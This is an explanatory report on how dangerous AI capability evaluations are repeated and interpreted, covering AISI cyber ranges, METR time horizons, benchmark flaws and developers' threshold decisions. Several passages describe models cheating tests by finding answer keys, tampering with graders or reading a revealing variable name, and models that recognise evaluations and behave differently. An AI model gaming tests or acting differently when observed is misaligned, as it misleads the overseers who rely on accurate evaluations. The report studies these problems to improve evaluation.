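The best published data on repeated runs of dangerous tasks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

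AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from the following month for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one success in ten attempts.

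A harder range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run.

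The table adds a 95% Wilson confidence interval for each success rate, calculated from the counts, and estimates of pass@2 and pass^2. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent.

| Model and range | Solved | 95% interval | At least one success in two runs | Success in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 20% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 53% | 7% |
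| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 53% | 7% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 53% | 7% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 100% | 100% |

The first model to complete The Last Ones succeeded in three of ten attempts. A rule requiring success in both of two runs would probably have missed this, because only 3 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. The three successes were enough for AISI to conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, at least once it had access to them. AISI drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from a single success.

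The wide intervals matter more for comparisons between models. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the April version, but chance alone would produce at least that large a difference in about a quarter of such comparisons between two models that each succeed 45% of the time. AISI had stronger evidence of improvement than this comparison alone, because the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to complete.

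AISI's charts of progress through The Last Ones show the lowest and highest number of steps that each model reached. This range shows the spread between runs, but unlike a confidence interval, it tends to widen rather than narrow as testers add runs.

For its collection of shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It recalculates this estimate on 1,000 random samples of its tasks and runs, so the uncertainty intervals reflect both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. For the strongest models, the intervals reach far above the estimate because those models almost never fail. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so repeating those tasks can't show how much further its abilities extend.

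Other evaluators publish average success rates, which are harder to interpret. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's average success rate was 100% on network attack tasks and 52% on tasks that involve evading detection. The 100% average means that every attempt succeeded, but the 52% average could mean either that the model always solves about half of the evasion tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each task about half of the time.

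### What happens after a second success

No published study appears to have tested models in a third run and beyond after confirming that they crossed a danger threshold. But studies of ordinary tasks provide enough data to estimate roughly how often a confirmed success holds in later runs.

Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 every time. Its overall pass rate was 19.3%, or about 84 passes in 435 runs. The 12 tasks it always passed account for 60 of these passes, so it passed the 12 inconsistent ones twice each on average.

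In a typical single run, the agent would therefore pass the 12 reliable tasks and about five others, or about 17 in total. It would pass only 12 of those 17, or 71%, again in all four remaining runs. On average, it would pass between 1.2 and 2.4 of the unreliable tasks in both of two given runs, depending on how its passes were distributed among them. If passing both runs counted as confirmation, about 13 or 14 tasks would be confirmed, and the agent would pass between 83% and 91% of those in all three remaining runs.

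A similar calculation works for the three stronger agents that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three times on OSWorld. The researchers report how often each agent succeeded in a single run and in all three, but not how often it succeeded in exactly two. Assuming that every inconsistent task had two successes and one failure gives the lowest possible figure for confirmed successes.

| Agent and tasks | Total runs | Single successes that hold in all later runs | Confirmed successes that hold in all later runs |
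|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 71% | 83–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 3 | 87% | at least 93% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 3 | 79% | at least 88% |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 3 | 70% | at least 82% |

On these tasks, requiring a second success removes many, but not all, of the results that wouldn't last. The percentages would fall with more runs, since each one is another chance to fail. They also describe individual tasks, so they don't apply directly to a threshold based on a whole-suite score, where the score's distance from the cutoff matters more.

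The Zero Energy test is the closest thing to a long follow-up on a dangerous task. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two successes would have confirmed that it could solve the range, and it then succeeded ten more times. These results show that the model can solve the range, but they don't rule out that it would fail one attempt in five, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

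## Re-testing an AI model after the test conditions change

Testers rarely repeat an evaluation exactly. Between tests, they may give the model more computing power, fix faulty tasks or switch to new software, and the developer may add safeguards or train the model further. Any of these changes can move a score across a threshold, and how to interpret the crossing depends on which changes were made.

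### More computing and more attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits cause testers to underestimate a model's ability. The researchers gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first solved a task. The same attempts therefore show both a model's score with the larger budget and what it would have scored with the usual one.

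| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 programming tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
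| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is unsurprising, because its budget rose by only about a third. But the models hardly improved on HealthBench either, even though its budget rose more than 600-fold. The gain on FrontierMath was 1.4 problems out of 12, and gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models.

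Cybersecurity is one of the areas where token limits matter most. In separate data from AISI, where the researchers work, all ten models tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore minimums, and a model just below a threshold at 50 million tokens might cross it at 100 million.

The comparison is biased toward larger budgets. A model keeps the credit for a correct answer even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so a larger budget can raise its score but never lower it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

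The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. The relevant score depends on the danger being tested. An attacker trying to break into a computer system finds out at once whether a method has worked, but a novice following bad advice in a laboratory may not find out for weeks.

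McFadyen and colleagues also used a confirmation rule. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A model that solves a task 30% of the time would meet that standard in only 47% of such tests. At large budgets, newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so a budget limit that suited older models may miss more of what newer ones can do.

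### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

A re-test can also give a different score because the testers have corrected a mistake. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. More runs could not have corrected these errors, but the engineers used the repeated failures to choose which problems to review.

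Leaked answers had the opposite effect. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original solution or specific details of the wording for some problems, which suggests it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used the software's release notes to work out a detail that the tests required but the instructions left out.

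Flawed problems and leaked answers can make a corrected score hard to interpret. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a model just reaches it by solving 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. If testers count those 31 successes as failures but keep the problems, the score falls to 369 out of 500, or 73.8%, which reverses the crossing. If they remove all 82 flawed problems, the score rises to 369 out of 418, or 88.3%, well above the threshold. Removing the problems is the better correction because a problem that rejects correct solutions measures ability poorly. But the model may also have seen answers to some of the remaining 418 problems, so 88.3% could still be too high.

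Even a few broken tasks can make a demanding threshold impossible to meet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, points out that no model can demonstrate 99% reliability if broken tasks cause scores to level off at 98%.

Some successes also turn out to be cheating, as when a model finds the answer key or tampers with the program that grades it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people review before METR finalizes the scores. A review that looks only for false successes can only lower a score, while an audit of failures, like OpenAI's, can only raise it. When a model is close to a threshold, testers need to check both successes and failures, and they should set the rules before they know which way the corrections will move the result.

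### METR's revised time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half of the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR times people on most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, and estimates the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

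Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates for models that it had already measured. METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It had also changed the definition or the human time of 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. METR gives old and new estimates for seven models, shown here in minutes with their 95% intervals:

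| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

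A developer could have set a danger threshold at two hours, though these estimates are not themselves danger thresholds. o3 would have crossed it, at 121 minutes, and the other six models would have stayed on the same side of it. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour threshold, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed a five-hour one. Both versions of GPT-4 would have dropped below a five-minute threshold.

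A rule that required o3's whole interval to be above two hours would have recorded no crossing either time, because both intervals include two hours. Six of the seven new estimates fall within the old intervals, and the exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But we should expect this much agreement, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept 155 of the old ones.

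METR also tested o3 with each combination of tasks and software. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. With the new tasks, it was 116 and 119 minutes. The rise in o3's estimate therefore came from the new tasks, since switching to Inspect lowered the estimate with the old tasks and barely changed it with the new ones. The 119 minutes is just short of two hours, but METR's main comparison gives 121 minutes for the same model, tasks and software. METR doesn't explain the difference, so whether o3 crosses the two-hour threshold depends on which figure the developer uses.

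The software had a larger effect on some other estimates. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed differences too large to attribute to chance, and both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools.

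The estimates changed again in March 2026, this time without any new runs. METR (2026) explains that its curve-fitting had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the model's horizon looked too long. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 1% reduction would put o3 back below two hours.

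At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon that METR had measured. METR re-analysed the same runs in several other ways:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks published online | 7 h 11 min |
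| Leaving out published tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Because the horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor basis for a precise cutoff.

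The estimate fell so much without the published tasks mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Still, Opus 4.6 would have crossed a threshold of eight hours, a full working day, only if the published tasks were included.

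All of these values fall within the model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as reported in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so it could not have tested a 24-hour threshold.

Outside researchers have analysed the data in other reasonable ways. METR bases its human times on people who finished the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also included people who failed, which lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's adjustment for errors in the human times had shortened Opus 4.6's horizon, so the two adjustments moved the estimates in opposite directions. The rate at which horizons double across model generations changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR's data are thus better suited to tracking the trend than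 to deciding whether one model has passed a fixed threshold.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models as the time humans need to complete them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can produce a large change in its estimated time horizon, which may partly explain why the two GPT-4 estimates fell so far.

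METR changed the measure again in November 2026, releasing a version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer whose threshold is based on the earlier tasks would need to test some models on both sets of tasks to find out whether the same number of hours still represented the same ability.

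### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that their internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

An internal difference need not affect the results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of capability.

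*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that when a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour, the measurement can be too high or too low. If testers repeat a test to confirm a threshold crossing and the model recognises it both times, both scores contain the same error, as they would with a biased grader. Testers can look for this error by comparing the model's scores on equivalent tasks that differ in how much they look like a test.

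### Is it still the same model?

Developers often add safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or adding a filter that blocks them. A model that solved 60 of 100 dangerous tasks might then solve only five. The drop would be good evidence that the safeguards work on those tasks, but it would not reverse the original crossing, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, and further training might remove the refusals.

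Models tested under the same name can also have different weights. McFadyen and colleagues note that Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview to test, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower. Someone who knew only the name might have concluded that repeated testing had brought out an ability the model already had when it was first tested.

Outsiders have a harder problem, because they usually reach a model through a hosted service, where the provider can change it without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes. A model assigns a probability to each candidate for its next token, and some services disclose these probabilities. The researchers collected them every hour for more than four months from 189 hosted models at ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 of the hosted models at seven providers. All but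 three of the suspected changes involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. Two providers the researchers contacted would not share details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The study suggests that unannounced changes are fairly common, but not that they often affect dangerous capabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists many possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A shift in the probabilities shows that something changed, but testers would need to rerun the evaluation to find out whether the model had become more or less capable.

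Testers can afford to check for model changes at every re-test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts the cost of its method at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. If a service hides log probabilities, *You've Changed* (2025) shows that testers can instead compare samples of ordinary text from different dates. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes checking for gradual changes under one name from telling two models apart, and cautions that methods designed for the second task often average out variation within a model. Testers who want to detect small changes need a reference sample from the version they originally evaluated.

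Sometimes a model cannot be re-tested. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

### Hidden ability, corrected error or new system

If a model with unchanged weights solves more tasks because it has more tokens, more attempts or clearer prompts, it already had the ability to solve them. When a threshold concerns what a model can do at its best, such a result can overturn an earlier negative one. A later failure under worse conditions doesn't overturn a genuine positive result, although a failure with a smaller budget may show that the ability is out of reach for attackers with little money.

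Repairing a task, correcting the statistics or cancelling a success that depended on cheating changes the measurement but not the model. These corrections can overturn a threshold crossing by showing that it never happened. Developers should apply them to the original runs where they can, so that random variation between runs isn't mistaken for the effect of the correction. Where METR's new tasks sample a somewhat different range of difficulty, the new score partly corrects the old one and partly measures something different.

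Further training, safeguards and undisclosed changes by a host all create a different system, which needs its own test. Powerful tools can also create a different system, even though the model's weights stay the same. If a developer gives a model a program that finds security flaws automatically, the combination may cross a threshold that the model could not cross alone. The result describes the model and the program together, but it is still important because attackers may be able to build the same combination.

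Extra training for an evaluation is the hardest case to classify. Brief training may only stop a model from refusing or teach it how to use the test software, while longer training may teach it new biology. To help tell these cases apart, testers could give the same training to an older model that was well below the threshold. If the older model also crosses the threshold, the training probably supplied much of the ability. If only the newer model crosses, it probably had most of the ability already, although it may instead learn faster.

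## What developers did after a threshold was crossed

When a test result changes, the company that built the model usually decides whether the model's rating should change too. Companies publish these decisions in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and in periodic risk reports. Because the companies choose what to include, these documents are weaker evidence than a designed experiment, but they show how developers have acted on real crossings.

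### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI rates its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

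A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The criteria don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model must succeed.

OpenAI announced its conclusions about Astra in stages. It published two posts in August 2026, the second titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), another post on 1 September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

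| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Astra may meet Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra meets Critical | Released Astra, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

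OpenAI took the most disruptive measures while the evidence was still preliminary, partly because it was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the firmer finding about the danger. By then it had new safeguards in place, so the finding didn't lead to another halt.

One of several benchmarks in the evidence, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and five attempts to exploit each one. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different one. OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer flaws, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. The drop from 100% doesn't measure the effect of any exposure in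 training, because the original benchmark combines the progress from all five attempts and gives credit for partial success.

OpenAI also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. It gave the model source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

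The second browser attack removed a specific reason for doubting the first. But Astra started from a working attack, so the second wasn't an independent success. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of attempts on either target, though failed attempts wouldn't cancel a genuine success. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems, so the Critical rating also depended on judgement.

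The outside testing company Irregular found less capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, some by exploiting previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never broke into a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the targets differed and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Seven failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in three. Still, Irregular's results alone would be a weak basis for a Critical rating.

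Three months later, AISI provided evidence closer to confirmation. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 completed runs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose security design had passed a review. Solving it fits the second route to Critical, an attack planned and carried out without help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, failed every run. OpenAI had rated that model only High, so AISI's test separated the two models as OpenAI's ratings did.

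AISI tested the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated network rather than repeating OpenAI's browser attack. Two such different tests are less likely to share an error than two runs of the same test, so their agreement is more informative. In response to the results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

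OpenAI has revised Astra's system card, for example to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. None of the revisions it lists through 29 September changes the Critical rating.

### Precaution and measurement

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model met this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons. Gentic.news notes that Anthropic was still uncertain whether Opus 4 could do this when it added the protections.

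This decision was a precaution, so it doesn't count as a crossing, confirmed or unconfirmed. Suppose a threshold is a 50% success rate and a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 6% to 51%, so the developer can't rule out a crossing, although the best estimate is far below the threshold. A second test with the same result couldn't rule one out on its own either, but the two tests together give 4 successes in 20 runs and an interval of 8% to 42%, which excludes the threshold. Someone who counted precautionary decisions as crossings would record a crossing confirmed on re-testing, even though the combined data show that the model is probably below the threshold.

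If a developer adds protections only after proving that a model has crossed a threshold, poor tests will tend to leave dangerous models unprotected. gentic.news argues that poor tests bias developers towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed, and that intermediate warning levels would help.

Google DeepMind's safety framework has included early-warning alerts since its first version in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The alerts apply at a lower level and lead to fuller tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind concluded after fuller tests that it had not reached the critical level. That conclusion didn't reverse the alert, which was a screening result and had indicated only that the model might be close.

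A model's safeguards also don't reliably indicate its test results. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it applied the protections for both. Similarly, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, so it committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by future frontier models. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes that commitment. Anthropic could therefore begin the extra work before determining whether a model had crossed the threshold.

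Astra's biology rating shows that a clear test result can still lead to a precautionary decision. OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could help with laboratory work. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
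| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds on the adjusted scores. The tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how testers treat refusals. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 successes, which implies 16 refusals. If testers exclude the refused questions, Astra answered 38 of the other 44 correctly (86%), which is still above the threshold.

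The virology result is close to a confirmed crossing. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied OpenAI's virology questions, tested a pre-release version of Astra on its own virology test, and the model scored 57.8% with refused questions excluded. OpenAI still described Astra as "precautionarily treated as High" because the High threshold concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, not how it scores on a written test. Repeating the virology test could confirm the score, but it wouldn't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

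Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI says without qualification that Astra "reaches" the High level. A reader who saw only that statement could mistake a precautionary judgement for a measured result. The rating also doesn't depend on a fixed number of crossings. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol as High too, although it exceeded only two of the four indicative thresholds. Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit knowledge test, about half a question short of the threshold.

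### When the threshold changes

A developer can also change whether a model meets a threshold by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and in August 2026 it used one to revise two thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the old threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

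The new wording is defensible. Almost any good reference work helps its readers, and experts could argue indefinitely about how much help is significant. Whether a model can replace a scarce specialist is a narrower question, and testers could examine it by giving one team the specialist and another the model. But the new threshold is harder to reach, and Anthropic adopted it when its models may already have met the old one. If Anthropic reported only whether its models met the new threshold, readers couldn't tell whether they had crossed the old one.

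Raising a threshold can make progress look like decline. Suppose a developer's first model crosses a threshold of 40 with a score of 50. The developer then raises the threshold to 70, and its next model scores 60. The published verdicts go from "crossed" to "not crossed" even though the second model is more capable. To avoid this, the developer could report the new model's result against both thresholds, or reassess the old model against the new threshold. METR similarly made its revised time horizons comparable by re-estimating models it had already measured.

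The second revision concerned AI research. Anthropic replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This evidence is relevant, but nobody can re-run it like a benchmark. The company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without the models, and its staff, projects and computing power are also changing.

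Anthropic relies on this sort of evidence partly because its clearest evaluations are saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right and the tests can no longer measure improvement. Repeating a saturated test will almost certainly confirm the first result, but it adds little information.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. It retired two of the tests it had used to assess High cybersecurity capability because models had saturated them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests in the table above. It also replaced two tests for Critical biology capability. In one of them, some early versions of a model had worked out how many correct answers to look for from a variable name containing "single_true". These are good reasons to change a test, but OpenAI can compare older and later models on these tests only if it keeps running the old ones or runs the new ones on older models.

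OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021. This makes results from different years easier to compare, as a fixed baseline does in a multiple sclerosis trial. A baseline that moved with current tools would instead measure how much a new model adds to the help people can already get. A model could therefore cross the threshold against the 2021 baseline but not against a current one, even if its answers were the same.

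Developers sometimes have to change their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, requires developers who sign it to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the top level must therefore add a higher one. Adding a level preserves the old verdict, but rewriting an existing level makes that verdict harder to interpret.

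### Why withdrawn crossings would be rare

Developers have written much more about detecting a crossing than about reversing one. METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies and identified nine common elements. All 12 policies explain how the company will update the policy, nine state when it will run evaluations, such as during training or before release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The common elements don't include rules for withdrawing a crossing or lifting the safeguards that followed it, although individual policies may contain them.

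OpenAI says that further studies of people working in laboratories may ultimately change its conclusion that Astra should count as High in biology. It doesn't say what result would be enough, or whether it would then remove any safeguards.

Developers can also relax safeguards without withdrawing their finding that a model crossed a threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. A company might do this because its filters block too much legitimate research, or because it has found a more precise way to stop misuse. We can't infer from looser safeguards that a model has become less capable, or from strict ones that it has crossed a threshold.

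Even if no developer had ever withdrawn a crossing, that would be weak evidence that crossings are stable. Suppose developers have announced 20 crossings, five of them are false, and developers re-test one model in ten, chosen at random. There is a 59% chance that they will re-test none of the five. The real chance of discovering a mistake may be lower, because a re-test can repeat the original error.

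Developers have little reason to re-test an old model. Its successor is usually more capable, so the safeguards will probably be needed anyway, and the company's testers are busy with the next release. If a re-test gave a lower score, the company would have to consider whether it had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Wrongly lifting safeguards is usually worse than wrongly keeping them, so a cautious developer might leave a doubtful rating in place, and that would often be the right decision.

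Multiple sclerosis registries have a milder version of this problem. Kalincik and colleagues found more reversals in patients who saw their neurologists more often, and a patient who never returns to the clinic can't have a recorded reversal. Similarly, if nobody re-tests a model, its rating stays in the system card with no follow-up to show whether it still holds.

Risk reports could provide some of this follow-up. One of Anthropic's reports has a section on models other than the main one under review, which gives the company a regular opportunity to reconsider older verdicts. However, reconsidering a verdict using old results would not re-test the model.

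Published assessments can change as well. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic then planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the version it had received and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended that readers use the original. With both versions available, readers can see whether a conclusion changed because of new evidence or new wording.

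### What reports would have to disclose

Outsiders can't judge whether a crossing would last unless they know how the developer established it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, sets out much of the information they would need. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard applies to benchmarks, and its designers expect it would be fairly easy to extend beyond chemistry and biology to areas such as cybersecurity.

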